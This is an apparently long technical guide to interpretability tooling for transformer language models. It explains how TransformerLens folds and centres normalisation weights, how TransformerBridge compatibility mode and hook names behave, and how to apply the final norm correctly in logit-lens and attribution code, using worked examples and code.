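Centring also turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm. Once the mean is zero, the standard deviation equals the root mean square, so both formulas divide by the same number. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses this to speed models up. It gives a method for finding when a network's earlier linear layers can absorb the centring, so that RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm without changing what the network computes.

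It's less clear how much centring helps with interpretation. *further comments* describes centring as removing one dimension that the model never uses, and its author admits to having no idea why this is useful. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends it for work on residual-stream lengths, because it gives the residual "a meaningful zero". That seems reasonable for a LayerNorm model, since the mean adds to the length without affecting any layer. But centring changes the length being measured, so centred lengths shouldn't be compared with lengths from the raw model.

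The equivalence can fail when a researcher edits the activations. Suppose an experiment sets the first coordinate of x to zero. In the raw model, (4, 1, 1) becomes (0, 1, 1), which LayerNorm standardises to (−1.414, 0.707, 0.707). In the centred model, (2, −1, −1) becomes (0, −1, −1), which standardises to (1.414, −0.707, −0.707). The same edit produces opposite vectors because zero is a different distance from the mean in the two models. Adding a fixed vector to the stream doesn't cause this problem.

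### Centring the unembedding

Softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits. After folding, the logit for token t is $w_t\cdot\hat x+b_t$, where $w_t$ is the token's row of $W_U$. Subtracting the average row $\bar w$ and the average bias $\bar b$ changes each logit to

$$(w_t-\bar w)\cdot\hat x+(b_t-\bar b)=\text{logit}_t-(\bar w\cdot\hat x+\bar b).$$

The part in the last brackets is the same for every token at a given position. It equals the average logit, so the new logits average zero. In the example the average is 1.414, and the logits become 0 for A, 0.707 for B and −0.707 for C. B's probability is still 0.58 and its lead over A is still 0.707.

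This step is easy to confuse with centring the reading weights, because both subtract means from the same matrix. Centring the reading weights subtracts the mean of each token's row and doesn't change the logits, whereas this step subtracts the mean over tokens and shifts the logits. After folding and both kinds of centring, B's row has changed from (0, −1, 0) in the checkpoint to (0.33, −1.33, 1). A researcher who compared the two rows without knowing about the processing might conclude that they came from different models.

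The shift varies from one position to the next, so comparing one token's logit across positions can give different results before and after centring. Centring also changes direct logit attribution for a single token. A component that adds 2 to every logit has an attribution of +2 for each token in the raw model and 0 in the centred one. The centred value is more informative because the component has no effect on the probabilities. Centring doesn't change attributions for the difference between two tokens' logits.

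By the algebra above, centring the unembedding shifts the logits and folding preserves them, although the TransformerLens compatibility guide gives folding as the reason that the processed model's logits don't match Hugging Face's. Someone who needs matching logits can therefore turn off unembedding centring and keep the other processing steps.

### Folding value biases

An attention head computes a value vector for each earlier token and takes a weighted average. If the value for token j is $W_V\hat x_j+b_V$ and the attention weights $a_j$ add up to one, the head's output is

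$$W_O\sum_j a_j(W_V\hat x_j+b_V)=W_O\sum_j a_jW_V\hat x_j+W_Ob_V.$$

The last term is the same whichever tokens the head attends to. Folding value biases sums this term over all the heads in a layer, adds the total to the layer's output bias and sets each $b_V$ to zero. The layer's output stays the same, but each head's output loses a constant vector. That vector includes any constant from the norm's β, because folding the norm moves it into $b_V$ first.

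For example, suppose a head has one-dimensional values of 5 and 1 before the bias, a value bias of 2, attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and $W_O = 1$. The raw head outputs 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 3 = 6. The folded head outputs 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4, and the other 2 comes from the layer's bias. Attribution to this head falls from 6 to 4, although the layer still writes 6.

Ablation experiments, which remove part of a model to see what changes, can therefore give different results in the raw and processed models. Setting this head's output to zero removes 6 in the raw model and 4 in the processed one. If the experiment instead blocks attention to the second token without rescaling the other weight, the raw head gives 0.75 × 7 = 5.25, and the processed head and bias together give 0.75 × 5 + 2 = 5.75. These results differ because the derivation requires attention weights that add up to one, and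 after blocking they no longer do. For the same reason, this step is invalid for a model whose attention weights never add up to one, such as one that lets part of the attention go to a learned "sink" instead of to a token.

### Refactoring the attention matrices

The fifth change is experimental and off by default. It relies on a point from Elhage and colleagues, that a head's behaviour depends only on two products of its matrices. Ignoring biases, a head's attention score between positions i and j is

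$$(W_Q\hat x_i)\cdot(W_K\hat x_j)=\hat x_i^\top(W_Q^\top W_K)\,\hat x_j,$$

so doubling every query and halving every key changes nothing. The same goes for $W_OW_V$, which takes a token's normalised vector to the head's output.

Many pairs of matrices give the same product, and TransformerLens picks one pair using the singular value decomposition. The decomposition splits a matrix into perpendicular directions and a size for each. For the value-output product, the sizes all go into $W_V$, so $W_O$ changes only a vector's direction, and the head's averaged value has the same length as its output. For the query-key product, each matrix gets the square root of the sizes. To include the query and key biases, TransformerLens treats each bias as an extra column of its matrix, multiplied by an extra input coordinate that always equals 1, and then decomposes the enlarged product.

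These steps preserve the attention pattern and the head's output, but they change the individual queries, keys and values. A claim about "coordinate 12 of the query" would have no meaning after refactoring. It might not even reproduce between two refactored copies, because the decomposition doesn't fix the sign of each direction, so two numerical libraries can return opposite signs.

The code does not support refactoring for models with rotary position embeddings, which most current models use. These models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, and the rotation comes between the query and key matrices. For example, if the difference in positions turns a key (0, 1) into (1, 0), its score with a query (1, 0) is 1. Doubling the first coordinate of every query and halving the second, and doing the reverse to the keys, would change no scores if there were no rotation.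 With the rotation, the query is (2, 0) and the key is (0, 2), which turns into (2, 0), so the score is 4. Rotary embeddings don't affect the value-output product, so refactoring that half alone would still be valid.

### What each step preserves

The table assumes a LayerNorm model, exact arithmetic and no edits to the activations.

| Step | Probabilities | Logits | Residual stream | Vector leaving the norm | Attention products | Also changes |
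|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding γ and β | Same | Same | Same | γ ⊙ x̂ + β becomes x̂ | Both rescaled by γ | Matrix and bias after each norm |
| Centring reading weights | Same | Same | Same | Same | Both lose the part that acts on the input's mean | Rows of the reading matrices |
| Centring writing weights | Same | Same | Each vector loses its mean | Same | $W_OW_V$ loses the output's mean | Embeddings and output biases |
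| Centring the unembedding | Same | One shift per position | Same | Same | Same | Attributions for single tokens |
| Folding value biases | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | Values, and each head's output |
| Refactoring attention | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | Queries, keys and values |

Matching output probabilities don't show which of these steps a library has applied. The quickest sign that the writing weights are centred is that the coordinates of a residual vector sum to zero. For the unembedding, it is that the logits sum to zero.

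Repeating a step should do no harm in principle. Centring weights whose mean is already zero changes nothing, and neither does folding a value bias that is already zero. But if the software leaves the old γ in place after folding it into the weights, a second pass would multiply them by γ again. TransformerLens now checks for the norm's parameters before folding and skips the step if they are missing, on the assumption that the model was saved after folding.

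### Architectures where a step is invalid

Folding γ works as before in RMSNorm models, but RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so centring the writing or reading weights can change the output. If the example model used RMSNorm, the logits for x would be 1.633, −1.225 and −0.408, with A the highest. Centring x first would change them to 1.414, 2.121 and 0.707, with B the highest. TransformerLens skips both kinds of centring for these models and prints a warning about the writing weights. It still centres the unembedding, because that step relies only on softmax.

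A single RMSNorm is enough to rule out centring the writing weights, because RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean as LayerNorm does. According to a comment in the older code, a training bug left some SoLU models (small research models) with LayerNorm in every block but RMSNorm before the unembedding. TransformerLens correctly doesn't centre these models' writing weights, but the same code seems to centre the rows of their unembedding, which would change the logits. Anyone reproducing a result on one of these models should first compare the processed model's probabilities with the raw model's.

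**Capped logits.** Gemma 2 limits its logits to the range from −30 to 30 by replacing each logit z with 30 tanh(z/30) before the softmax. Subtracting the same constant from every z changes the gaps between the capped values. For example, logits of 30 and 20 become 22.8 and 17.5, a gap of 5.4. Subtracting 20 from both first gives 10 and 0, which become 9.6 and 0, a gap of 9.6. This changes the probabilities but not the order of the tokens. TransformerLens turns off the centring of the unembedding for models with such a cap.

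**Norms placed after a layer.** OLMo 2 normalises the output of each attention and MLP layer instead of its input. You can't fold the norm's γ into the weights before it, because the norm would then divide by a different number. For example, if a layer's output is (1, 1) and γ is (1, 3), RMSNorm gives (1, 3). With γ folded into the earlier weights, the norm receives (1, 3) and returns (0.45, 1.34). You can't fold γ into later weights either, because the norm's output is added to the residual stream and later layers read the sum. TransformerLens switches off folding and the centring of writing weights for the whole model. This is slightly stricter than necessary, since the γ of OLMo 2's final norm could be folded into the unembedding. Gemma 2 has norms both before and after each layer, and only the ones before a layer can be folded.

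TransformerLens also supports what it calls shortformer models, which add a position vector p to the input of the queries and keys instead of to the residual stream. Because p is added after the norm, a folded matrix would multiply p by γ too, and centring the matrix would discard p's mean. TransformerLens doesn't allow folding or either kind of centring for these models, although the algebra doesn't seem to rule out centring the unembedding.

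**Scales stored as offsets.** Gemma 2 stores γ − 1 instead of γ and adds the 1 back when it runs. The RMSNorm documentation from the software company Modular lists this offset as a separate setting, which should be 1.0 for Gemma-style norms. The example's γ of (1, 3, 1) would be stored as (0, 2, 0), so code that folded the stored numbers directly would set the rows for A and C to zero. After a correct fold, the stored numbers have to be 0, because storing 1 would make the norm double every component.

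Gemma models also multiply the token embedding by the square root of the number of residual dimensions, a factor of 48 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py* (2026) provides a separate stage for such adjustments, before any folding or centring. Hugging Face's embedding code for Gemma already includes the factor, so there is a risk of applying it twice.

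**Mixture-of-experts models** have several alternative MLPs, called experts, in each block, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In principle, γ could be folded into the router and every expert. TransformerLens skips this, apparently for a practical reason. Its *Special Cases* explains that a tiny numerical error can become a large one by making the router choose a different expert. In a test on Mixtral at half precision, the logit errors had a standard deviation of about 0.002. *Special Cases* recommends leaving the weights of such models unprocessed.

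Folding in low precision causes rounding errors in ordinary models too. Each product of γ and a weight is rounded when stored, which in bfloat16 can change it by up to 0.4%. TransformerLens advises against processing in reduced precision, so a researcher who needs folded weights should load the model in float32 before folding.

The checks for OLMo 2, shortformer models and capped logits are in the function that loads a model by name. `process_weights_` rewrites a model already in memory and skips those checks. It also has no option to leave value biases unfolded, so it folds them every time. Anyone who uses it on an unfamiliar architecture first has to work out which steps are valid.

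## Choose between raw weights and a compatibility mode

How a script loads its model determines whether any of this processing happens. For years the standard TransformerLens loader, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, folded and centred the weights unless the user switched those steps off. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced version 3.0 on 17 April. It introduced a loader called TransformerBridge that keeps the raw weights, and Larson recommends it for all new work. Two researchers who accept the library's defaults can therefore start from different weights if one wrote a script in March and the other in May.

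The bridge also runs different code from the old loader. The old loader copies a checkpoint's weights into TransformerLens's own transformer implementation, so developers had to adapt each new architecture to it, and any mistake produced a model that differed from the original. The bridge runs Hugging Face's implementation and attaches hook points to it through an adapter for each architecture, which makes new models much easier to add. Version 3.0 supported 48 architectures, and by September 2026 TransformerLens's *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* listed more than 140 architecture families.

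### What the compatibility call does

One extra line restores the old processing:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()
```

The call has a switch for each of the five steps in the previous section. `fold_ln`, `center_writing_weights`, `center_unembed` and `fold_value_biases` are on by default, and `refactor_factored_attn_matrices` is off. `disable_warnings` only silences messages about old names. Setting `no_processing=True` skips all five steps and keeps the old hook names, which helps when running an old script on raw weights. TransformerLens also recommends it for debugging, because an error that remains under `no_processing` can't come from the weight processing.

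Switching off the five steps one by one follows a different path through the code from `no_processing`. In the bridge's source, TransformerLens still takes the weights out of the model, passes them through the architecture's adapter and puts them back, whereas `no_processing` skips all of that. This could matter, because on VaultGemma, a relative of Gemma 2, TransformerLens developers found that compatibility mode moved the logits by 9.6 even with every processing step disabled and the stored weights unchanged.

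It's also hard to tell from a running script whether the weights are raw. The source registers the old hook names as soon as it creates the bridge, although according to the compatibility guide they become available only after the call. TransformerLens's migration guide also shows an old name working alongside its replacement. An old script with a new loading line may therefore run to the end on raw weights without any error. Checking `bridge.compatibility_mode` doesn't help, because it is True even under `no_processing`. It is safest to save the call's arguments with the results.

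The call overwrites the weights in memory, and only reloading the model restores the originals. Calling it again with `no_processing=True` leaves the processed weights in place. The guide warns against calling it twice because the second call subtracts the means again. That should be harmless in exact arithmetic, but there is no reason to rely on it. In a notebook, loading the model and making the call in the same cell prevents an accidental second call on the same weights.

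Comparing raw and processed weights requires two bridges. The loader accepts a Hugging Face model that is already in memory, but it's better to load a separate copy for each bridge, since processing one bridge might change the other if they share a model.

### Upgrading an old script

Suppose an old script loads GPT-2, runs it on "The quick brown fox" and reads the residual stream before block 6:

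```python
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache("The quick brown fox")
resid = cache["blocks.6.hook_resid_pre"]
```

The new version changes the loader, the model's name and, optionally, the hook's name:

```python
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache("The quick brown fox")
resid = cache["blocks.6.hook_in"]
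```

Without the compatibility call, several numbers change. The table shows the algebraic predictions for GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, and for a Llama model, which uses RMSNorm and has no value biases.

| Quantity | GPT-2 after the upgrade | Llama after the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, loss and attention patterns | Same | Same |
| Logits | One shift per position | One shift per position |
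| Residual stream | Each vector regains its mean | Same |
| Vector entering an attention or MLP layer | x̂ becomes γ ⊙ x̂ + β | x̂ becomes γ ⊙ x̂ |
| Output of one attention head | Regains its mean and a constant from the value bias | Same |
| Rows of $W_U$ | No longer include γ or the centring | No longer include γ or the centring |

If the previous section's three-dimensional model had RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, the vector y would be (1, 1, 4) under both loaders. Its logits would go from (1.225, −0.408, −0.816) to (0.408, −1.225, −1.633). Each logit would fall by 0.816, so the probabilities would stay the same. A script that only caches residual vectors from a Llama model should therefore give the same results after the upgrade, but one that measures their lengths or cosines in GPT-2 will not.

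Adding `enable_compatibility_mode()` reverses all the changes in the table, but not a change in the tokens. Some tokenizers, including OLMo's, add an end-of-text token to every prompt. TransformerLens removes it in the bridge but not in the old loader, so "the last position" could refer to a different token after the upgrade. The bridge also accepts a `revision`, but its documentation only describes passing it to the calls that load the configuration and the weights. Someone who needs a fixed tokenizer version can load it separately and pass it through the `tokenizer` argument.

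### Are attributions from raw weights wrong?

The compatibility guide recommends processed weights for the logit lens and direct logit attribution, on the grounds that raw weights produce "different (wrong) attributions". This is true of code written for processed weights, because such code can take shortcuts that don't work on raw weights. After folding, the final norm has no γ or β, so a lens can standardise the residual vector and multiply by $W_U$. After centring, each component's output has a mean of zero, so an attribution can skip subtracting the mean.

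Both shortcuts fail on raw weights. In the previous section's LayerNorm example, x = (4, 1, 1) standardises to (1.414, −0.707, −0.707). Multiplying that by the raw $W_U$ gives 1.414 for A and 0.707 for both B and C, so the lens would rank A first. The model's own logits rank B first, because γ triples the coordinate that B depends on.

The attribution is even worse. Suppose x is the sum of two components' outputs, (4, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and we want to know what each contributed to B's lead over A.

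| Calculation | First component | Second component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula on raw weights | +0.94 | −0.24 | +0.71 |
| Shortcut on processed weights | +0.94 | −0.24 | +0.71 |
| Shortcut on raw weights | −2.83 | −0.71 | −3.54 |

B actually leads by 0.71, but the shortcut on raw weights puts A ahead by 3.54 and attributes that lead mainly to the component that favoured B. This kind of mistake is easy to catch because the contributions don't add up to the model's logit gap.

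Raw weights give the right answer if the formula includes γ, β and the mean subtraction. A logit lens that calls the model's own final norm and unembedding gives the same probabilities in either mode. Attributions for a single token can still differ, because centring the unembedding removes whatever a component adds equally to every token's logit, and folding value biases moves a constant from the heads to the layer. The raw attributions then measure a slightly different quantity, so calling them wrong would be too strong.

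### Will the logits match Hugging Face's?

The same guide describes folding as mathematically equivalent, but also gives it as the reason that "logits will not match HF". GPT-2's logits do differ from HF's under the default settings, but this is because TransformerLens centres the unembedding, so setting `center_unembed=False` should make them match. Gemma 2's logits should match even under the default settings, since TransformerLens skips that centring for Gemma 2.

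The guide again advises against compatibility mode for generating text, for "the same reason". That reason doesn't apply here, because the shift doesn't change any probabilities. The documentation in the bridge's source correctly lists generation, the top token and the loss as unaffected.

Raw weights don't guarantee identical logits either. The bridge always uses the plain "eager" implementation of attention, which lets hooks read the attention scores, whereas Transformers normally picks a faster one. According to TransformerLens, the resulting difference is about 0.001 in float32. A test for closer agreement needs the Hugging Face model to be loaded with `attn_implementation="eager"` too.

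All this assumes that the software applies only valid steps, and sometimes it hasn't. Arcee's AFMoE architecture has norms both before and after each layer. When TransformerLens developers ran compatibility mode on a 6-billion-parameter AFMoE model, the loss rose from 2.34 to 10.87, about the same as guessing at random among 50,000 tokens. Their other checks on the model had passed, and so had the tests on a tiny AFMoE model with random weights. The tiny model may have passed because an untrained norm usually has every γ at 1, so folding it changes nothing. The developers switched off folding for the architecture.

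A smaller error affected StarCoder2, a family of code models. The bridge gave some attention biases the wrong shape, and compatibility mode changed log-probabilities by 0.032 without an error message. The developers' automated sweep missed the problem because the only tests that turn on compatibility mode need the old loader as a reference, and the sweep ran without that loader. A model that TransformerLens lists as verified may not have passed in compatibility mode, so it is worth taking a minute to compare its probabilities before and after turning the mode on.

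### Running the original implementation

A researcher can also avoid choosing a mode by using a library that never processes the weights. NNsight runs the Hugging Face implementation and lets the user read or change values during the run. It inherits Hugging Face's naming, so the list of blocks is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) is a thin wrapper around NNsight that gives parts like this the same name in every supported model.

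The case for running the original is strongest where a reimplementation contains an error. TransformerLens' *Releases* lists a fix in version 2.8.1 for Llama 3.1, which had the wrong rotary base, the number that sets how fast the rotation angles in the model's rotary embeddings grow with position. Version 2.15.1 fixed Llama's rotary embeddings again. A result from an earlier version may therefore describe a model slightly different from the one Meta released.

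The old loader can also discard a deliberate change to a model. A comment under *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* gives code for loading a GPT-2 with its LayerNorms disabled. The code has to reset the small constant under the square root to disable the norms, because TransformerLens overwrites the constant stored with the model.

The bridge reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because for some architectures it recomputes attention with its own code so that hooks can reach the intermediate values. While adding Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, TransformerLens developers found that this code rotated the wrong pairs of coordinates, which changed the logits by up to 13.6. They also found a bug that left the bridge's attention code in training mode, so dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, could stay on while a researcher was reading activations. The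 developers fixed this in summer 2026, but anyone with results from an earlier 3.x version should check that two identical runs give identical activations.

Running the original also has a risk, because Hugging Face can change it. Before version 4.54 of Transformers, a Llama or Qwen block returned a tuple whose first item was the residual stream. From 4.54, it returned the residual stream directly. According to Dumas, this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

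It's easy to see why nothing crashed. Suppose that an experiment runs eight prompts of 20 tokens through a model with 4,096 residual dimensions, and sets the last token's vector to zero:

```python
layer.output[0][:, -1] = 0
```

With a tuple, `output[0]` is the full 8 × 20 × 4,096 array, and the line clears the last token's vector in all eight prompts. Without the tuple, `output[0]` is only the first prompt's 20 × 4,096 array. The same line then clears the last of the 4,096 coordinates at each of that prompt's tokens and doesn't change the other seven prompts. The model's predictions would hardly change, and the researcher might conclude that the layer doesn't matter.

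nnterp runs several checks when it loads a model, including one on the shapes of the outputs, and Dumas reports that they caught the change on its first day. Its own accessor, `model.layers_output[5]`, returns the residual stream whether or not the block wraps it in a tuple. Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks, not guarantees. Access to attention probabilities is especially fragile, because it relies on the names of variables inside Hugging Face's code.

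Anyone using NNsight, nnterp or the bridge therefore needs to pin the versions of both Transformers and the interpretability library. Transformers changes quickly. It had reached version 5.22 by late October, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

### One hook name, several meanings

Even with the right weights and versions, the same hook name can refer to different vectors in different models. In GPT-2 under compatibility mode, `hook_attn_in` gives the residual stream just before the norm that precedes attention. OLMo 2 has no norm there, and according to TransformerLens's guide, the hook gives the residual stream after attention instead. A comparison of the two models at `hook_attn_in` would use vectors from different stages of the block.

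DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 models compress keys and values together into a smaller vector, so there is no clean place to read the separate inputs for queries, keys and values. TransformerLens doesn't provide hook names for those inputs on these models, so code that requests them fails with a visible error.

Embeddings vary more quietly:

- Hugging Face's code for Gemma applies the square-root scaling of the token embeddings before the hook, so `embed.hook_out` contains the scaled vector. The translation model M2M100 works the same way. Another translation model, Marian, applies the same factor after the hook, so the name gives the unscaled vector. With 1,024 dimensions, the two would differ by a factor of 32.
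- `hook_embed` gives the plain token embedding in GPT-2. In BLOOM, which normalises its embeddings first, it gives the normalised version.
- `hook_pos_embed` gives GPT-2's position vector, which the model adds to the residual stream. In a model with rotary embeddings it can lead to the output of the rotary module, which never enters the stream.

RWKV, a recurrent language model, poses a similar problem. During inference, Hugging Face's implementation halves the residual stream every few layers and rescales the weights to compensate. A plot of residual lengths by layer would therefore show sudden drops unrelated to what the model learned. Describing the vector in words ("the residual stream before block 6, before the norm") and giving the hook name avoids the problem in all these cases.

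### Current versions and a rule for choosing

TransformerLens has continued to change since 3.0. The package index depscope listed version 3.1.0 in *transformer-lens* by early May 2026. The release announcement described the options `n_devices` and `n_ctx` as removed, but they were back in the source by June. The default is still raw weights, according to the repository's September documentation. The old loader still works in version 3, but the next major version will remove it, according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*. Larson adds that the old hook names may be removed at the same time. There are also new alternatives, such as interp-engine, which Lin (2026) announced in *Introducing* on 31 August for the interpretability site Neuronpedia.

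| Library and loader | Version | Default weights | What a cached residual vector contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens, `HookedTransformer` | 2.x, deprecated in 3.x | Folded and centred | No mean in LayerNorm models; the raw vector in RMSNorm models |
| TransformerLens, TransformerBridge | 3.0 onwards | Raw | The raw vector |
| TransformerBridge with `enable_compatibility_mode()` | 3.0 onwards | Folded and centred | As for `HookedTransformer` |
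| The same call with `no_processing=True` | 3.0 onwards | Raw | The raw vector |
| NNsight | Depends on the Transformers version too | Raw | The raw vector, sometimes inside a tuple |
| nnterp | Depends on the Transformers version too | Raw | The raw vector |

A reproduction of a published result should use the same weights as the original. For a TransformerLens result from before April 2026, these are usually processed weights, and installing the library version that produced the result is safer than relying on compatibility mode to imitate it. If the result depends on a downloaded lens or sparse autoencoder, the reproduction should use the weights it was fitted on.

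Raw weights are the better choice for new work. Any library that runs the Hugging Face model can produce the same activations, which makes the result easier for others to check. The only drawback is having to write out the norm in full. Compatibility mode is most useful for running existing code that takes the shortcuts, on an architecture where the probabilities before and after the call agree.

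## Apply the final normalisation correctly in a readout

With raw weights, a logit lens has to include the whole final norm. For the Hugging Face version of GPT-2, that takes three lines:

```python
out = model(ids, output_hidden_states=True)
h = out.hidden_states[6]
lens_logits = model.lm_head(model.transformer.ln_f(h))
```

The list of hidden states starts with the embedding, so entry 6 is the residual stream after six blocks. The safest way to write a lens is to call the model's own norm and unembedding, because handwritten code can easily leave out a step or do it twice and still produce a plausible list of words.

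The earlier example shows how much these mistakes matter. It has x = (4, 1, 1), γ = (1, 3, 1), β = 0 and three tokens, A, B and C.

| Calculation on x | Logits for A, B and C | Top token and probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.41, 2.12, 0.71 | B, 0.576 |
| γ left out | 1.41, 0.71, 0.71 | A, 0.503 |
| γ applied again to folded weights | 1.41, 6.36, 0.71 | B, 0.990 |
| Whole norm applied twice | 1.30, 3.41, 0.16 | B, 0.862 |
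| No norm at all | 4, −1, −1 | A, 0.987 |

As in the previous section, leaving out γ changes the top token. Applying γ twice is harder to notice here because the top token is still right and only the confidence is wrong. In a real model, with thousands of different γ values, applying it twice could also change the order of the tokens.

Skipping the norm does less damage if a library has already folded γ into $W_U$ and centred the residual stream. The norm then only divides by σ, which can't change the order of the logits unless there is an output bias. In the example, x becomes (2, −1, −1), the logits become 2, 3 and 1, and B still comes first, with a probability of 0.665. Code that skips the norm can therefore rank tokens correctly on processed weights but incorrectly on raw ones.

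### Mistakes in real code

A tutorial in the Tuned Lens documentation loads GPT-2 through TransformerLens with `fold_ln=False` because, according to a comment in the code, the tuned lens applies the final norm itself. With folding on, $W_U$ would already contain γ, and a lens with its own copy of the norm would multiply by γ again.

The reverse problem is normalising a vector twice, which happens when someone normalises it before passing it to an output module that includes the norm. In OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.nn.lm_head*, the output head can have its own norm and bias. One version of the head also has a learned scaling factor for each token, so multiplying by the unembedding matrix alone could rank the tokens incorrectly.

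Leaving out a norm inside a block causes similar errors. A reader of a tutorial on Llama 2 passed token embeddings straight to an attention layer and couldn't reproduce the tutorial's activations. The model normalises its input before attention, and the activations matched once the reader added that step.

Another mistake is to apply the final norm to every entry in Hugging Face's list of hidden states. In the forum thread *Last layer hidden state*, a user with 13 hidden states from the 12-block GPT-2 asks whether the last one comes before or after the final norm. In Hugging Face's code for GPT-2 and Llama, it has usually come after, while all the others are unnormalised. Normalising the last one again would raise B's probability in the example from 0.576 to 0.862.

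Since this can vary between architectures and versions, it's worth checking on the installed version:

```python
torch.allclose(model.lm_head(out.hidden_states[-1]), out.logits, atol=1e-3)
```

If this returns True, the last entry is already normalised, and getting the last block's unnormalised output requires a hook. (For a model that caps its logits, the cap has to go on the left-hand side first.)

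In another forum thread, *Outputs.hidden_states ... always returns the same logit regardless of the question*, a user wanted to decode every layer of an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and wrote the norm by hand. The code has several problems. It subtracts a mean, which Llama's RMSNorm doesn't do. It computes one mean and one standard deviation over the whole array, so all the tokens in the prompt share a scale. It also treats the last hidden state like the others.

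None of these obviously explains why the logit never changed. The user may have been looking at the first position of the prompt, where the activations are the same for any two prompts that start with the same token.

Older library versions can also skip the norm. According to a changelog on Safety CLI, TransformerLens 2.3.0 added RMSNorm to the function that normalises residual vectors for readouts. Earlier versions presumably returned the vectors of Llama-type models unchanged, so it would be sensible to rerun old attributions on these models before relying on the attribution magnitudes.

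### Recomputing the scale or freezing it

A readout can compute the norm's denominator from the intermediate vector or from the final one. Suppose an earlier layer of the example model has the vector h = (2, 0.5, 0.5), which is half of x. Recomputing the denominator for h cancels the halving, so the lens gives B the same probability as it does for x, 0.576. Freezing the denominator at its value for x halves the logits to 0.71, 1.06 and 0.35, and B's probability falls to 0.456.

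The recomputed version is the usual logit lens, because a model that stopped at h would normalise h by its own scale. The frozen version measures how much of the final logits the stream already contains. Its advantage is that the blocks' contributions add up, so the change in logits from one layer to the next is the contribution of the block in between.

TransformerLens' helper function `accumulated_resid` collects the residual vectors from every layer and can normalise them, but its method has changed. In its older documentation, *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, the function divides every layer's vector by the final layer's scale. In its newer source code, *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), the function recomputes the scale for each layer, but only when the user requests the whole stack. If the user requests the layers up to block 6, for example, the function still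 uses a frozen scale, taken from the norm at the start of block 6.

Both versions of the documentation include the same example, in which a tiny model is given the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the". The rank of " road", counting from 0, improves from 4,442 at the embedding to 6 at the end. All nine ranks are the same in both versions because the example uses folded weights and ignores output biases, so the choice of scale multiplies all of a layer's logits by the same positive number. This scaling would still change the probabilities, so a reproduction that matches the original's ranks but not its probabilities may just be using a different version.

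With an output bias, even the ranks can change, because the frozen lens shrinks the logits that come from a short vector but not the bias. If the bias adds 0.5 to A's logit, the recomputed lens on h gives A 1.91 and B 2.12, so B still ranks first. The frozen lens gives A 1.21 and B 1.06, so A ranks first.

### The β term and output biases

The output bias that GPT-2 gains from folding comes from the final norm's β. The unembedding turns β into $W_U\beta$, which gives each token a bias that is the same at every position and layer. For example, β = (0.5, 0, 0) would produce the bias of 0.5 for A above. RMSNorm has no β, so the problem mostly affects LayerNorm models such as GPT-2 and Pythia.

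The instruction "normalise, then multiply by $W_U$" is ambiguous. With raw weights, the norm adds β, so the result includes the bias. With folded weights, $W_U\beta$ is stored in a separate bias vector, so multiplying by $W_U$ alone leaves it out. The TransformerLens documentation describes both versions as valid and common in the literature, and recommends folding the weights first to leave the bias out.

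Including the bias gives the better estimate of what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer, while leaving it out shows which tokens the vector itself favours. The difference is clearest for a vector that carries no information, such as (1, 1, 1), which LayerNorm turns into zeros. All three tokens tie until the bias is added, which puts A first.

In GPT-2, the bias mostly favours common tokens. An informal replication of the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 small found a correlation of 0.656 between a token's output bias and its log frequency in a sample of 300,000 tokens. The replication scored each lens by the rank it gave the model's top token, taking the median over 60 prompts. At layer 0, the logit lens gave that token a median rank of 43 out of about 50,000, and removing the bias worsened the rank to 910.

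With the bias included, a token's rank partly measures how common the token is. The model's top token is often a comma or a word like "the", and a lens that ranked tokens purely by frequency would also put those near the top. A rank of 43 at layer 0 therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has nearly computed its answer by that point.

A rank of 910 is still much better than the chance rank of around 25,000, so the vector seems to contain some information about the prediction. Token frequency could explain part of this, though, because the rows of $W_U$ can also favour common tokens. A simple control is to rank the same answers by the bias alone and report the result next to the lens's rank. If the lens does barely better, the activation adds little to its ranking.

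Logit caps like Gemma 2's matter less because they preserve the order of the tokens, so they affect a lens's probabilities but not its ranks. In direct logit attribution, the contributions add up to the logit before the cap. In the earlier Gemma 2 example, they would add up to the gap of 10 before capping, not the 5.4 after.

### Why attribution needs a frozen scale

The model computes a logit with a single denominator, so direct logit attribution must use that denominator for every component. The table uses the earlier split of x into (4, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), where B leads A by 0.71, and compares the frozen scale with two alternatives.

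| Calculation | (4, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale frozen at its value for x | +0.94 | −0.24 | +0.71 |
| Each component normalised with its own scale | +0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Component removed and scale recomputed | +1.41 | 0 | +1.41 |

Only the frozen scale gives contributions that add up to the actual lead. Giving each component its own scale makes a small output count as much as a large one. Removing a component is a legitimate experiment, but it measures something different because it also changes the scale applied to the remaining components.

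β needs care here as well. If the code passes each component through a norm that includes β, it adds β once per component. With a hundred components, the total would contain β a hundred times, whereas the model adds it once. The correct approach is to leave β out of the components and list $W_U\beta$ as a separate contribution.

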